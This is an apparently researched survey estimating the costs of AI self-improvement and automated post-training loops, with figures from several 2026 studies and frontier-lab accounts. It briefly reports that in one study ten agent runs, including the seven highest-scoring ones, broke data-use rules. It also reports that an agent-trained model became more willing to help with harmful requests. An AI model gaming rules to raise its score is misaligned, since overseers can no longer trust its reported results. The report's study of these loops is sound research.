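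At that rate, the API fees for one problem are at most 5 × 48 × $4, or $960. The agents tried about 160 methods per problem, which adds 80 GPU-hours of training, or only $280 even at $3.50 an hour. The total is about $1,240 per problem, or less than $8 per method, excluding the cost of scoring the trained models.

The best method for each of the ten problems beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. On the seven problems where human researchers also proposed ideas, the agents passed the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. Five agents working that long cost $128 in API fees, while one human idea could take eight hours and cost $1,200. Chen, Wen and Kirchner acknowledge that the comparison favours the agents, because the humans could not test and revise their ideas and the agents' score is the best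 of about 150 noisy results.

### Which results feed back into the system

Most of these pipelines reuse results only within a project. The AI Scientist keeps notes on its experiments, ScientistTwo revises its ideas in light of earlier failures, and Anthropic's agents read each other's findings. None of this changes the code or the model that runs the next project. The 2024 AI Scientist paper named a closed loop that produces self-improving AI as a future aim. AIDE² comes closer to that aim, because its research tasks include improving the scaffolds of research agents.

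In the most direct case of feedback among these studies, one Claude model helped train a more capable one. In the August study, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 could create training examples but not change the training method. In about 60 hours, it tried more than 50 sets of examples. The best set, with about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 tested the examples on the early Opus 4.8 itself, so the result didn't have to carry over from a smaller model.

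Anthropic describes the winning solution as roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its normal alignment procedure. The comparison appears to be based on the number of training examples rather than dollar cost. The evaluation covered only the ten behaviours that Sonnet 5 was trying to fix, while Anthropic's full procedure has to cover many more. The experiment also started from a model that Anthropic had already paid to build, and it improved the model's behaviour rather than its ability to do research.

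## What does it cost when the loop trains a model?

Published loops that train a model have cost from about $30 for a ten-hour run on one chip to about $12,000 for a four-day search by a team of agents. Renting GPUs usually costs several times as much as the agents' tokens. These experiments come closest to an AI building its successor, because they change a model's weights. But in most of them, the agent trains a much smaller model than the one it runs on, and starts from a model that someone else paid to build.

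Developers build a language model in two phases. Pretraining on a huge collection of text produces a base model, which can continue a passage but is poor at following instructions. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, also called an instruct model. This phase can use example answers (supervised fine-tuning), pairs of better and worse answers (preference optimization) or rewards for correct answers (reinforcement learning). The loops in this section automate post-training.

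### Why the bill moves to GPU-hours

In a scaffold loop, a new agent is ready to test as soon as its code is written. A training loop has to train each candidate first, so its cost is roughly:

candidates × (training GPU-hours + testing GPU-hours) × hourly rent + the agent's API fees

The cost of testing also becomes part of the GPU bill, because the candidate is an open-weight model running on rented chips. The agent running the loop may need few tokens, since it spends much of its time waiting for jobs to finish.

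In *PostTrainBench*, Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave each agent one H100, a base model of 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, and ten hours to raise the model's score on one benchmark. In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to write short Python functions. Its first attempt, on 203,178 examples, ran for almost six hours and then timed out. The agent cut the training set to 20,000 examples, later used 30,000, and raised the score from 0% to 37.3%.

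That run took 9 hours 20 minutes and cost $4.62 in API fees. At the $2.50 to $3 an hour that Rank and colleagues assume, the GPU cost $23 to $28. The failed first attempt alone cost $14 to $17, at least three times the API bill. *AIProver* (2026) gives Amazon's list price for September 2026 as $6.88 an hour, at which ten hours would cost $69.

With an expensive agent, API fees can still be a large part of the cost of a short run. Running all 28 combinations of model and benchmark cost up to $840 in GPU time. The API fees appear to cover the same 28 combinations. They were $600 to $750 for Claude Opus 4.6, which had the best average score, 23.2%. GPT-5.2 scored 21.4% for under $35 in fees. The most expensive agent, Qwen3 Max, cost about $910 in fees and scored 7.4%, no better than the untrained models.

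Those scores date from March 2026, when the official instruct models averaged 51.1%. Agents have since closed much of the gap. On Qwen3-4B, one of the four base models, *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports 36.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 44.8% for the official instruct model and 4.5% for the base model. Budgets have stayed small. *RSI-Prime* (2026) used a newer version of the benchmark with the same ten hours on one H100, and *LLM Agents for Automated Post-Training via Structured Recipe Optimization* (2026) allowed 20 hours on one GPU for runs that trained a model in several subjects at once.

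### RSI Arena: ten agents with $3,500 each

In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) set a broader task. They asked ten frontier models to build a general assistant without telling them which benchmarks it would be judged on. Each agent started from the base version of Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, which has about 30 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion of them for each token. Each had six days, from 29 September to 5 October 2026, and up to 1,000 GPU-hours and $300 in API credit. The agents chose the data, wrote the training code and decided which version to submit.

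The whole study used about 13,000 GPU-hours and cost about $47,000 at cloud prices, including $5,000 for API calls and other expenses. Without that $5,000, the rate was $3.23 per GPU-hour, so one agent's full budget was worth about $3,500. Together the agents used 6,905 GPU-hours and $1,050 in API credit, for a total of about $23,400. API fees were less than 5% of that total.

To score the results, Huang and colleagues measured how far each model had moved from the base model towards Nvidia's own instruct version:

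progress = 100 × (model's score − base score) / (Nvidia's score − base score)

On a test of following precise instructions, for example, the base model scored 15.0%, Nvidia's version 33.3% and GPT-6 Astra's model 27.7%. Astra's model therefore closed 12.7 points of the 18.3-point gap, or 69%. The table gives the median over 12 benchmarks and a rating from blind votes by people who compared two answers to their own questions. The dollar figures are each agent's GPU-hours at $3.23 per hour, plus its API fees.

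| Agent | GPU-hours | API fees | Estimated cost | Gap closed | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 761 | $288 | $2,750 | 76% | 1,095 |
| Grok 4.7 | 303 | $299 | $1,280 | 47% | 1,038 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 974 | $53 | $3,200 | 42% | 1,025 |
| GLM-5.3 | 932 | $45 | $3,060 | 52% | 1,024 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 613 | $16 | $2,000 | 57% | 1,002 |
| Kimi K3 | 666 | $51 | $2,200 | 35% | 982 |
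| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 19 | $7 | $70 | 41% | 981 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 1,000 | $127 | $3,360 | 45% | 938 |
| Step 5 Preview | 637 | $49 | $2,110 | 32% | 934 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 999 | $116 | $3,340 | 41% | 887 |

Nvidia's own version had a human rating of 1,094, level with Astra's model. These ratings adjust for length and formatting, because voters tended to prefer longer answers and more lists. Without the adjustment, Nvidia's version led by 1,182 to 1,161, which means it should win about 53% of votes between the two. Nvidia's version also ran with its reasoning mode switched off, so Astra's model tied with a weakened version of Nvidia's model.

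Spending more was not associated with better results. GPU-hours had a correlation of −0.21 with human rating and −0.01 with benchmark progress. Gemini 3.8 Flash stopped after 12 hours and spent about $70, and people preferred its model to two that had cost over $3,300 each.

This is weak evidence about the value of computing power. With ten agents, a correlation, positive or negative, has to be stronger than about 0.65 to stand out from chance. The agents also differed in skill, and a poor researcher can waste a lot of computing power. A fair test would run the same agent several times with each of several amounts of computing power. Huang and colleagues ran each agent once, and they say the result doesn't show that computing power is unimportant.

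As in scaffold loops, most of the cost came from the search rather than from producing the final result. By GPT-6 Astra's own account, the jobs that produced its submitted model took 8.7 GPU-hours, about 1% of the 761 it used. The rest went on experiments, tests and discarded versions. Twice it found benchmark questions in its training data and started again from the base model. GLM-5.3 spent seven hours and 39 test jobs on memory errors before writing its own training program, which ran about seven times faster.

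In a second stage, each agent received the votes on its own model and had three more days, 500 GPU-hours and $150 in API credit, for a total of about $1,800 per agent. Eight of the ten narrowed their gap to Nvidia's version in the human ratings. Astra's model had closed 76% of the benchmark gap before this stage and 87% after it, but the median change across the ten was only 2 points. DeepSeek's model gained the most in human ratings, and its typical answer grew from 61 tokens to 508. The experiment can't separate the effect of the feedback from that of three more days of training.

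Safety was not part of the task, and MiniMax's model gave more help with harmful requests after the second stage. Its score on a test of this, where lower is safer, rose from 2.6 to 24.5. Checking for and repairing such changes would add to the cost of any model meant for release.

### Matching an official release for $12,000

A team of four AI agents matched the official instruct version of Qwen3-4B for about $12,000. In *Athanor*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave each of four Claude Opus 5.5 agents a machine with eight GPUs and asked them to post-train the Qwen3-4B base model. After 104 hours, the team's model scored 67.3 on the six benchmarks that guided the search, against 66.5 for the official version. On a second set of benchmarks, which the agents didn't know about, the team's model scored 48.2 and the official version 47.9.

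The team had 32 GPUs for 104 hours, or up to 3,328 GPU-hours. At the RSI Arena rate of $3.23 per GPU-hour, that would cost about $10,700, so GPU rent was probably most of the $12,000, which also covers the agents' tokens. The agents ran 500 jobs and requested 255 full evaluations, so the average job cost about $24, including its share of the evaluations and tokens.

The tasks differ too much to conclude that spending four times as much as Astra did in RSI Arena closes the last quarter of the gap. Athanor's agents could see their benchmark scores as they worked and had starter code that already ran, while the RSI Arena agents had to get training to work on their own. Zhou and colleagues' model is also smaller, at 4 billion parameters, though it does slightly more arithmetic per token than Nemotron because it uses all of its parameters for every token.

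The $12,000 also depends on earlier spending by others. The agents could not call a stronger model for help, but much of the public data they trained on had been generated by others using stronger models. Their recipe combined known methods. All four agents settled on the same public collection of worked reasoning within the first hour, and Zhou and colleagues see this lack of variety as the clearest limit on what the agents achieved. Adding more copies of the same agent would raise the cost without necessarily adding new ideas.

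### What one training step costs

A loop repeats the same few steps many times, so the price of one step gives a rough idea of what a longer loop would cost. In *SERA*, Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter coding model for about $2,000. That price covers generating the training examples and training on them, which took 960 GPU-hours at about $2 an hour.

The researchers save money mostly through how they check examples. A stronger "teacher" model changes some code and writes a description of the change. The teacher then tries to reproduce the change from the description alone, and the researchers keep attempts that share enough lines with the original. This avoids setting up and running software tests for every example. The researchers estimate that reaching the same performance with an earlier reinforcement learning system costs 26 times as much.

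The finished model solves 49.5% of SWE-bench Verified, or 54.2% when it can read a longer history. The Darwin Gödel Machine reached a similar 50% for $22,000, but spent that money improving a scaffold rather than training new weights. SERA's researchers designed the training recipe themselves, so the $2,000 covers one step of a loop and excludes any search for a better recipe. A loop that trained 80 such models, to match the 80 agents the Darwin Gödel Machine tested, would cost about $160,000 before any testing.

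Adapting a model to a single codebase cost Shen and colleagues about $1,300. Matching Devstral-Small-2, a strong open-weight coding model, took about $9,000.

Smaller models and training sets make repeated training affordable. In *Agentic Data Engineering for LLMs*, Ding, Shen and colleagues (2026) had agents choose 384 of 3,840 worked examples to train a model with 7 billion parameters. The training method stayed fixed. A run included five selections when one agent directed the research and fifteen when three did. API fees ranged from $62 to $240 per run.

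GPUs are an additional and much larger cost. The larger runs used 72 leased Nvidia H20 chips, and the mathematics runs took about 14 hours to reach their final average score. At $2 per H20-hour, the rate used in *Learn Now, Use Next, Trust Later* (2026), renting all 72 chips for that long would cost about $2,000, nine times the $216 in API fees.

Tripling the number of attempts raised the average score on held-out coding benchmarks from 32.5% to 34.8%, but the average on held-out mathematics benchmarks stayed at about 62%. In the later part of the larger mathematics runs, the average score on the test that guided the search rose from 47.8% to 54.4%, while the score on a held-out test fell from a peak of 46.7% to 41.1%. Both tests have only 30 problems, so some of this is noise, but we would also expect this pattern if the extra spending went into fitting the strategy to the test that guided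 the search.

In Andrej Karpathy's *autoresearch*, an agent edits and runs the training code for a small language model on one GPU, while the test stays fixed. Ten hours on an H100 would cost $25 to $30 at Rank and colleagues' rates, plus API fees. ASI-Arch searches for new neural network designs, so its cost depends on how many it trains and how large they are.

Two systems cited by Huang and colleagues come closer to self-improvement in the strict sense, because the model being trained produces its own training material. In Absolute Zero, a model generates problems for itself to solve, and self-adapting language models (SEAL) write their own training data. Researchers don't need to rent a separate, stronger agent for such a loop, so nearly all of its cost can be GPU time. They must be able to change the model's weights, which rules out the strongest commercial models for everyone except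 their developers.

### Do gains on small models carry over to large ones?

None of these loops pretrained a frontier model, which would cost vastly more. The models they trained are small:

| Experiment | Model trained | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PostTrainBench, one run | 1.7 to 4 billion parameters | Up to 10 | Up to about $60 |
| Agentic data engineering, larger mathematics run | 7 billion | About 990 (est.) | $2,200 (est.) |
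| SERA, one training recipe | 32 billion | 960 | $2,000 |
| RSI Arena, GPT-6 Astra's first stage | 30 billion, 3 billion active | 761 | $2,750 (est.) |
| Athanor, team of four | 4 billion | Up to 3,328 | $12,000 |

In RSI Arena and Athanor, the agents' own models did not change. To close the loop, the improved model would have to direct the next round of research, and a model with 4 billion parameters is a much weaker researcher than Claude Opus 5.5. Huang and colleagues say future experiments need to close the loop.

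The results can still matter to a frontier laboratory if a recipe found on a small model also works on a large one. Astra's figures show how much money depends on this. Suppose a laboratory wants to post-train a model with 100 times as many active parameters, about 300 billion, using the same number of tokens and equally efficient hardware. Each job would then need about 100 times the GPU-hours:

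| | GPU-hours | Cost at $3.23 each |
|---|---|---|
| Search on the small model | 761 | $2,460 |
| Train the large model once with the winning recipe | 870 | $2,810 |
| Repeat the whole search on the large model | 76,100 | $246,000 |

Searching on the small model and then training the large one once costs about $5,300, provided the recipe also works on the large model. Otherwise the laboratory has to search on the large model itself, which costs almost 50 times as much. The real figures would be higher, since a large model needs more training data to improve on what it already knows, but researchers search on small models because of this difference in cost.

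Evidence is mixed on whether recipes carry over to other models. In Anthropic's two experiments with automated researchers, one method found on a small model gave no measurable gain on Claude Sonnet 4, while others still produced gains on models up to 4.7 times as large. Gains can therefore carry over to somewhat larger models, but 4.7 times is far less than 100 times. Ding and colleagues leave testing their strategies on other model families to future work.

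In pretraining, researchers can fit a curve that predicts how performance improves with more computation, as long as the training procedure stays the same. Zhou and colleagues point out that no stable law of this kind is known for post-training when the procedure itself changes, and the purpose of these loops is to change it. A laboratory therefore can't use such a curve to predict the result at full size, and has to pay for at least some large runs.

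Many of these gains also come from stronger models. SERA learns from a teacher, and the public data behind Athanor's result came largely from models more capable than the one it trained. Shen and colleagues note that a student can only slightly exceed its teacher, and that reinforcement learning may be the only way forward at the frontier, where no stronger teacher exists. Helping a small model catch up with larger ones is therefore easier than improving the best model available, and knowing that the former costs a few thousand dollars is little help in estimating the cost of the latter.

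## What do the reported figures leave out?

Most published figures cover the API fees or GPU rent for one successful run. They leave out failed and exploratory runs, comparison runs, repeats, salaries, benchmarks that other people built, and subsidised computing. The experiments in the Darwin Gödel Machine paper probably cost about $60,000 in total, compared with $22,000 for the main run. Running the main comparison with three seeds would have cost $126,000.

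### The Darwin Gödel Machine's project cost

Zhang and colleagues put the cost of the main run on SWE-bench at about $22,000 and each of two comparison runs at about $10,000, for a total of about $42,000. They ran each version once. Running each with three seeds would cost about $126,000, or $84,000 more.

Some of the paper's experiments have no published cost, including a third comparison version that always built on the best agent so far. The table includes rough estimates for these.

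| Item | Cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Main run | $22,000 | Reported |
| Two comparison runs | $20,000 | Reported |
| Third comparison run | $10,000 | Assumes the same price as the other two |
| Testing the first and best agents on Claude 3.7 Sonnet | $2,300 | 400 tasks at $5.83 |
| Three full runs and three comparison runs on Polyglot | Up to $6,000 | Under $1,000 each |
| Total for these experiments | About $60,000 | |
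| Preliminary runs | Unknown | |
| Salaries | $75,000 | Assumes 500 hours at $150 |

Zhang and colleagues used preliminary runs to choose a model and to set the score an agent needed for the 200-task test, but they don't report what those runs cost. Few groups publish such a figure. The Little Scientist, the pattern-finding project described earlier, is an exception, and reports that 57% of its tokens were used to find problems with the setup. If preliminary runs made up the same share of Zhang and colleagues' total, they would add about $29,000 to the $22,000 run, but this is only a guess because the two projects are so different.

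Salaries could easily exceed all the other costs. The paper has five authors and doesn't report their hours. At the $150 an hour used earlier, one person working full-time for three months would cost $75,000, though a graduate student would cost much less. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their method may be cheaper than paying experts to build a coding agent by hand. That may be true for someone who runs the finished code, but the comparison includes the salaries of the engineers who built rival agents and omits those of the people who built the Darwin Gödel Machine.

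### Benchmarks and test environments

A coding loop needs tasks that a computer can score, and most groups download them for free. *daVinci-Env* gives an idea of what such tasks cost to build. Its collection, OpenSWE, has 45,320 environments, each containing a code repository, the software it needs and a script that tests whether an agent has fixed a particular bug.

AI agents built the environments from changes that programmers had proposed on GitHub. The system checked each environment by running tests that had to fail on the original code and pass with the programmer's fix in place. About 8% of some 572,000 candidate changes became working environments. Construction cost $891,000, or about $20 per environment.

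Many of these environments were still of little use. In some, the tests didn't match the bug description, so an agent couldn't solve the task by following it. In others, the description revealed the answer. To find the useful ones, the researchers had a model attempt each task four times and kept those it solved once or twice. This filtering cost another $576,000 and left roughly 9,000 environments.

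The total of $1.47 million is about $163 per useful environment. At that price, a set of 60 tasks like the one in the Darwin Gödel Machine's search would cost about $9,800, and a benchmark of 500 tasks about $82,000. These figures are rough because the $576,000 also paid for about 13,000 worked solutions that the researchers used to train models. They released the environments publicly, so the next group can use them for free and has no reason to include them in its run cost.

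### Subscriptions and donated computing

*The Kitchen Loop* (Roy, 2026) describes a loop that ran on flat-rate subscriptions. An agent uses a software product as a customer would, reports what breaks, fixes it and tests the fix. The loop mainly improves the product, but it also repairs its own scripts. In seven weeks, it completed over 285 iterations on two products and made 1,094 changes to their code.

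This cost $305 to $405 a month. A Claude plan cost $200, subscriptions to OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini cost $20 each, and automated code review cost about $15. The rest paid for test servers and data services. Roy puts the cost at $0.38 per change. Seven weeks at $350 a month would be about $565, or $0.52 per change, so Roy's figure seems to cover only about five weeks.

The tokens would have cost far more at list price. Roy did not measure the cost of each iteration, so any estimate has to rely on figures from other $200 Claude plans. Product Compass' *Claude Code Pricing* reports a month of use that would have cost $1,588 through the API. *Anthropic Subscriptions Offer 5x+ More Value Than OpenAI* (Megalaa, Kan and Patel, 2026) calls subscription plans "highly subsidized" and links to the same firm's earlier finding that a $200 plan can cover $8,000 worth of tokens. At those two rates,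 seven weeks of Claude use would cost between $2,600 and $12,900 at list price, or about $2.30 to $12 per change. That is 6 to 31 times Roy's figure, though the top of the range assumes that the loop used everything the plan allowed.

The plan still costs $200 a month, although EconoTimes' *Claude Drops Five-Hour Cap for Verified Ultra Subscribers* (2026) reports that Anthropic has renamed it. But other groups may not get the same discount. According to Product Compass, Anthropic has stopped third-party tools from running on its subscriptions, so a group with its own scaffold might have to pay list price.

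The loop also needed some supervision, which Roy estimates at 30 to 60 minutes a week when it runs smoothly. At $150 an hour, that would cost $325 to $650 a month, about as much as the subscriptions or more. The most common reason to step in was that a model had silently undone earlier work while merging conflicting changes.

Donations can hide costs in the same way. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge several grants, a private donation, and resources from corporate sponsors and the governments of Ontario and Canada. Such support reduces what the recipients pay, but not what it would cost others to repeat the experiment without it.

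### Why one cheap run is weak evidence

Repeat runs are the easiest cost to skip, and skipping them can change the conclusion. In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) re-tested two methods in which an agent writes notes after each task and consults them on later ones. They ran each method three times on three web-browsing benchmarks, using GPT-5 mini. A single run through the 812 tasks in WebArena, one of the benchmarks, cost about $25.

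Scores varied between runs even without notes, and keeping notes raised the standard deviation in 17 of 24 comparisons. On 180 tasks involving the code-hosting site GitLab, one method widened the gap between the best and worst runs from 4.4 to 7.8 percentage points. On a set of 48 tasks, the gap reached 10.4 points. A standard deviation calculated from three runs is unreliable, so the overall pattern is stronger evidence than any single gap.

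The likely reason is that each run builds on its early luck. When the website failed to load in some map tasks, the agent estimated the distance with a formula for the shortest path between two points on a sphere. This occasionally gave the right answer, so the agent saved the trick in its notes and kept using it. The earlier a run picked up the trick, the more often the agent used it. Ye and colleagues studied agents that change only their notes, but a scaffold loop could have the same problem, because every new agent descends from earlier ones that happened to score well on a noisy test.

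The order of the tasks mattered even more. In WebArena's default order, the better method raised the average score from 54.8% to 56.3%, a gain that could be due to chance (p = 0.23). But the default order starts with easier tasks. When the researchers tried two shuffled orders, the same method scored 49.8% and 50.7%, about 4.5 points below the agent without notes. Giving the model more information about the tasks and the website when it wrote its notes recovered only 31% of the loss.

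Someone who paid for one run in the default order could therefore have reported an improvement and missed the loss. Ye and colleagues needed 21 runs on WebArena alone to find it, and at $25 each those runs would cost about $525. They considered testing every task three times within each run as well, but judged it too expensive, at nine times the cost of the usual single run.

### How the number of seeds grows

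The number of repeats needed depends on the size of the difference. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of σ, and each of two versions has n runs, the difference between their averages has a standard error of

σ × √(2/n)

For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference δ at the usual 5% significance level, δ has to be about 2.8 standard errors. Solving for n gives

n ≈ 16 × σ²/δ²

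Halving the difference therefore quadruples the number of runs, and the cost with it.

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured σ for finished coding agents by running each one ten times on the 500 bugs of SWE-bench Verified. The median σ was 1.5 points. With that σ, detecting a 5-point difference between two agents takes 2 runs of each, a 2-point difference takes 9, and a 1-point difference takes 36. One run through the 500 bugs costs $645 with Claude Opus 5, as calculated earlier, so the 72 runs needed to detect a 1-point difference would cost about $46,000.

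Comparing two self-improvement loops is more expensive because it requires repeating the whole search. The Darwin Gödel Machine's three Polyglot runs had a standard deviation of 2.3 points. The table uses that figure to estimate the cost of testing the system against one of its $10,000 comparison versions on SWE-bench, and of comparing two $87 searches like SIFT's run with o3-mini.

| True difference | Seeds per version | Darwin Gödel Machine and one comparison version | Two $87 searches |
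|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 4 | $128,000 | $700 |
| 2 points | 21 | $672,000 | $3,700 |
| 1 point | 84 | $2.7 million | $14,600 |

Nobody has published a standard deviation (σ) for the SWE-bench runs, and the strength of the paper's main result depends on it. The full system beat the version without self-improvement by 11 points in one run of each. That gap is more than three standard errors if σ is 2.3 points, which makes luck an unlikely explanation, but less than two if σ is 4.3, as it was on the 48-task set in Ye and colleagues' study. Small differences are much harder to establish, which is why the AIDE² researchers could not afford a firmer answer from their ignition test.

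Getting a better program takes far fewer runs than proving that one method beats another. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had AI agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, running each of six combinations of agent and model 52 times. Comparisons based on three runs put the weaker combination ahead 28% to 44% of the time, and separating the agents reliably would have taken roughly 39 to 113 runs of each. But keeping the best of three attempts reliably produced a better program than a single attempt.

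A search costing a few dollars can be worth the money even when it provides very little evidence about the method behind it, but only if someone checks the attempts before relying on the results. Ten of the 312 runs broke the rules on how to use the data, including the seven with the highest scores.

### What a paper would need to report

Researchers report these costs in different units, and even the same term can mean different things. *h1* points out that two theorem-proving systems both report results for a single attempt, but one allows up to 16 revisions of its plan per attempt and the other allows 50 rounds of work.

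Rules for reporting scores are stricter in places. Terminal-Bench's leaderboard, for example, requires at least five public trials per task, according to *DeltaSelect* (2026). A similar minimum for costs might look like this:

| What to report | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| What the loop changed, and which models it used | A better scaffold and a better model are different products |
| Fresh input, cached input and output tokens for each model, plus GPU-hours and chip type for rented or owned hardware | Readers can recalculate the cost at any price |
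| The amount paid, and the list price of the same usage | Subscriptions and credits can hide most of the cost |
| The number of versions tested, and the number of tasks each one attempted | Testing is usually the largest expense |
| The number of complete runs of every version, including failed and exploratory ones, and their total cost | The main run may be a small part of the project |
| The spread between runs, and results in shuffled order if the agent learns from a sequence of tasks | A single run can be lucky |
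| Hours of human work during the run | Supervision can cost more than the tokens |

Of these, the token breakdown would probably help most. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka found that the same job on the same model cost $0.08 per run with one agent and $1.86 with another at list prices, mainly because the first got much more of its input from the cache. A total in dollars or tokens would not show this difference in caching.

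Most of the items on the list would cost almost nothing to report, since model providers already count tokens for billing. The costs in *h1* come from recorded token use and include failed attempts. Repeat runs are the expensive item, but a group that can afford only one run can still say so and report the rest.

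## How do these costs compare with frontier training budgets?

The final training run of a leading model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and the experiments leading up to it cost several times as much. GPT-4.5's final run probably cost about $390 million, which would pay for nearly 18,000 runs of the Darwin Gödel Machine at $22,000 each. The gap in computation is even wider, because a dollar spent on API fees buys much less computation than a dollar spent renting chips.

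### What a final training run costs

Companies rarely publish what they spent on training a model, so most figures are outside estimates. Many come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Its best-known study, *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), estimated costs for up to 45 models using three methods.

One method of estimating a training run's cost adds the cost of electricity to a share of the price of the chips, since chips last for years and serve many runs. If a laboratory buys $800 million of chips, expects to use them for four years, and devotes all of them to one run for three months, the run takes up a sixteenth of their expected life, so its share of the price is $50 million. A second method multiplies chip-hours by the market rent, which also covers the cloud company's profit. A third also counts research staff.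 For GPT-4 and Google's Gemini, staff and chips each cost tens of millions of dollars.

Cottier and colleagues used the chips-and-electricity method and found that the cost of a frontier model's final training run had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. At that rate, the cost multiplies by about 1,100 over eight years, and the ends of the interval give factors of 256 and about 5,000.

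Epoch AI used the rental method for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025:

| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 chips | 40,000 | 100,000 |
| Days of training | 90 | 165 |
| Rent per chip-hour | $1.50 | $3 |

Multiplying the three low estimates gives a cost of $130 million, and multiplying the three high ones gives $1.2 billion. Both extremes are unlikely, because all three numbers would have to be low or high at once. The geometric mean of the two is about $390 million, for 185 million GPU-hours. If the three uncertainties are independent, the cost has an 80% chance of being between about $200 million and $750 million.

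When the amount of computation is known but the cluster isn't, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates the cost by converting FLOP to GPU-hours and multiplying by the hourly rental price.

As of mid-2026, Epoch AI listed xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. On H100s running at 40% of their peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, the run would take about 350 million GPU-hours and cost about $700 million at $2 per GPU-hour. Reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently than pretraining, so the run may have averaged only 20% of peak, which would double the cost. Newer models may have cost more, but their developers haven't published enough to tell.

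Training costs don't rise with every release. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5's final training run used less computation than GPT-4.5's, although developing GPT-5 probably took more once experiments are included.

### How much goes on experiments

OpenAI's 2024 spending most clearly shows the difference between the cost of a final run and the cost of all research compute. According to press reports that Epoch AI compiled, OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute and $1.8 billion on running models for users. It also recorded $1 billion for research compute, a cost it was spreading over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which brings the full research cost to $2 billion and the total for research and training to $5 billion.

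Final runs of released models cost about $480 million, only 9.6% of that $5 billion, and GPT-4.5 probably accounts for most of it. The remaining $4.5 billion paid for experiments, synthetic data, and models that OpenAI never released. These figures are rough, partly because they come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so the last quarter is a projection. If OpenAI spread its research costs over three years instead of two, the total would be $6 billion and the share 8%.

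Denain and Wu found a similar pattern at two smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public. MiniMax spent $141 million on research and training compute over a year, 22.6% of it on final runs. Z.ai spent $216 million, 12.3% of it on final runs. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Leaving out the Hailuo models' final runs lowers the share to about 12%, but this is probably too low because the total still includes the experiments behind those models.

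A company that follows the leaders should need fewer experiments because it can copy what worked. MiniMax's higher share fits that idea but Z.ai's does not, so Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive.

Self-improvement loops also consist mostly of experiments, so research compute is a better comparison for them than a final training run. In RSI Arena, the jobs that produced GPT-6 Astra's submitted model took about 1% of Astra's GPU-hours, a smaller share than final training runs took at any of the three companies. That may be because Astra, unlike a frontier laboratory, could run many of its experiments at full size.

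### What company accounts show for 2025 and 2026

Anthropic published its accounts in its IPO prospectus in October 2026. Kanchwala's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $42 Billion Loss & $518 Billion Spending Plan* gives the full-year figures for 2025, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives those for the first half of 2026. Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026) gives the second-quarter figures, and Dina's *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (2026) gives the third-quarter figures from an amended filing.

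| Period | Compute and infrastructure | Revenue | Compute per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $7.33 billion | $4.6 billion | $1.59 |
| First half of 2026 | $8.9 billion | $16.3 billion | $0.55 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $5.6 billion | $11.6 billion | $0.48 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $9.9 billion | $17 billion | $0.58 |

Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023. Josh You calculates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that this spending has grown about fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI.

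These totals include the cost of serving customers, so they are far larger than Anthropic's research budget. Revenue gives a rough way to separate the two. OpenAI's 2024 figures imply that running models for users cost about half of what they paid. If serving customers cost Anthropic 30% to 50% of its third-quarter revenue, $1.4 billion to $4.8 billion was left for research and training, or $6 billion to $19 billion a year. If final training runs took a tenth of that, as at OpenAI in 2024, they would cost $600 million to $1.9 billion a year. The estimate depends heavily on the assumed cost of serving customers, and the share spent on final runs may have changed.

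Dollars also don't measure computation consistently. Anthropic bought about half of its third-quarter compute under short-term deals, which according to the filing are significantly more expensive than its multi-year contracts. Staff now cost about a sixth as much as compute. Dina reports $1.7 billion for personnel in the third quarter, which covers all employees, not only researchers.

Audited accounts that journalists obtained show that OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 (Zitron, 2026, *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*). The accounts also show that about $19 billion of this went to research and development, including salaries as well as computing, according to a Chinese news report (财联社, 2026, *上市前夕“负重”狂奔！OpenAI去年支出高达340亿美元*). Epoch AI cites a projection of about $9 billion for research and training compute in 2025, up from $5 billion the year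 before, so compute may have been just under half of the research and development spending.

### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

The best-known low figure comes from DeepSeek, a Chinese company. According to its technical report, training DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model from December 2024, took 2.788 million GPU-hours on Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. Pretraining took 2.664 million of those hours. At an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour, the total comes to $5.576 million. DeepSeek later reported another 147,000 GPU-hours, or $294,000, for R1, a reasoning model that it built from V3's base model.

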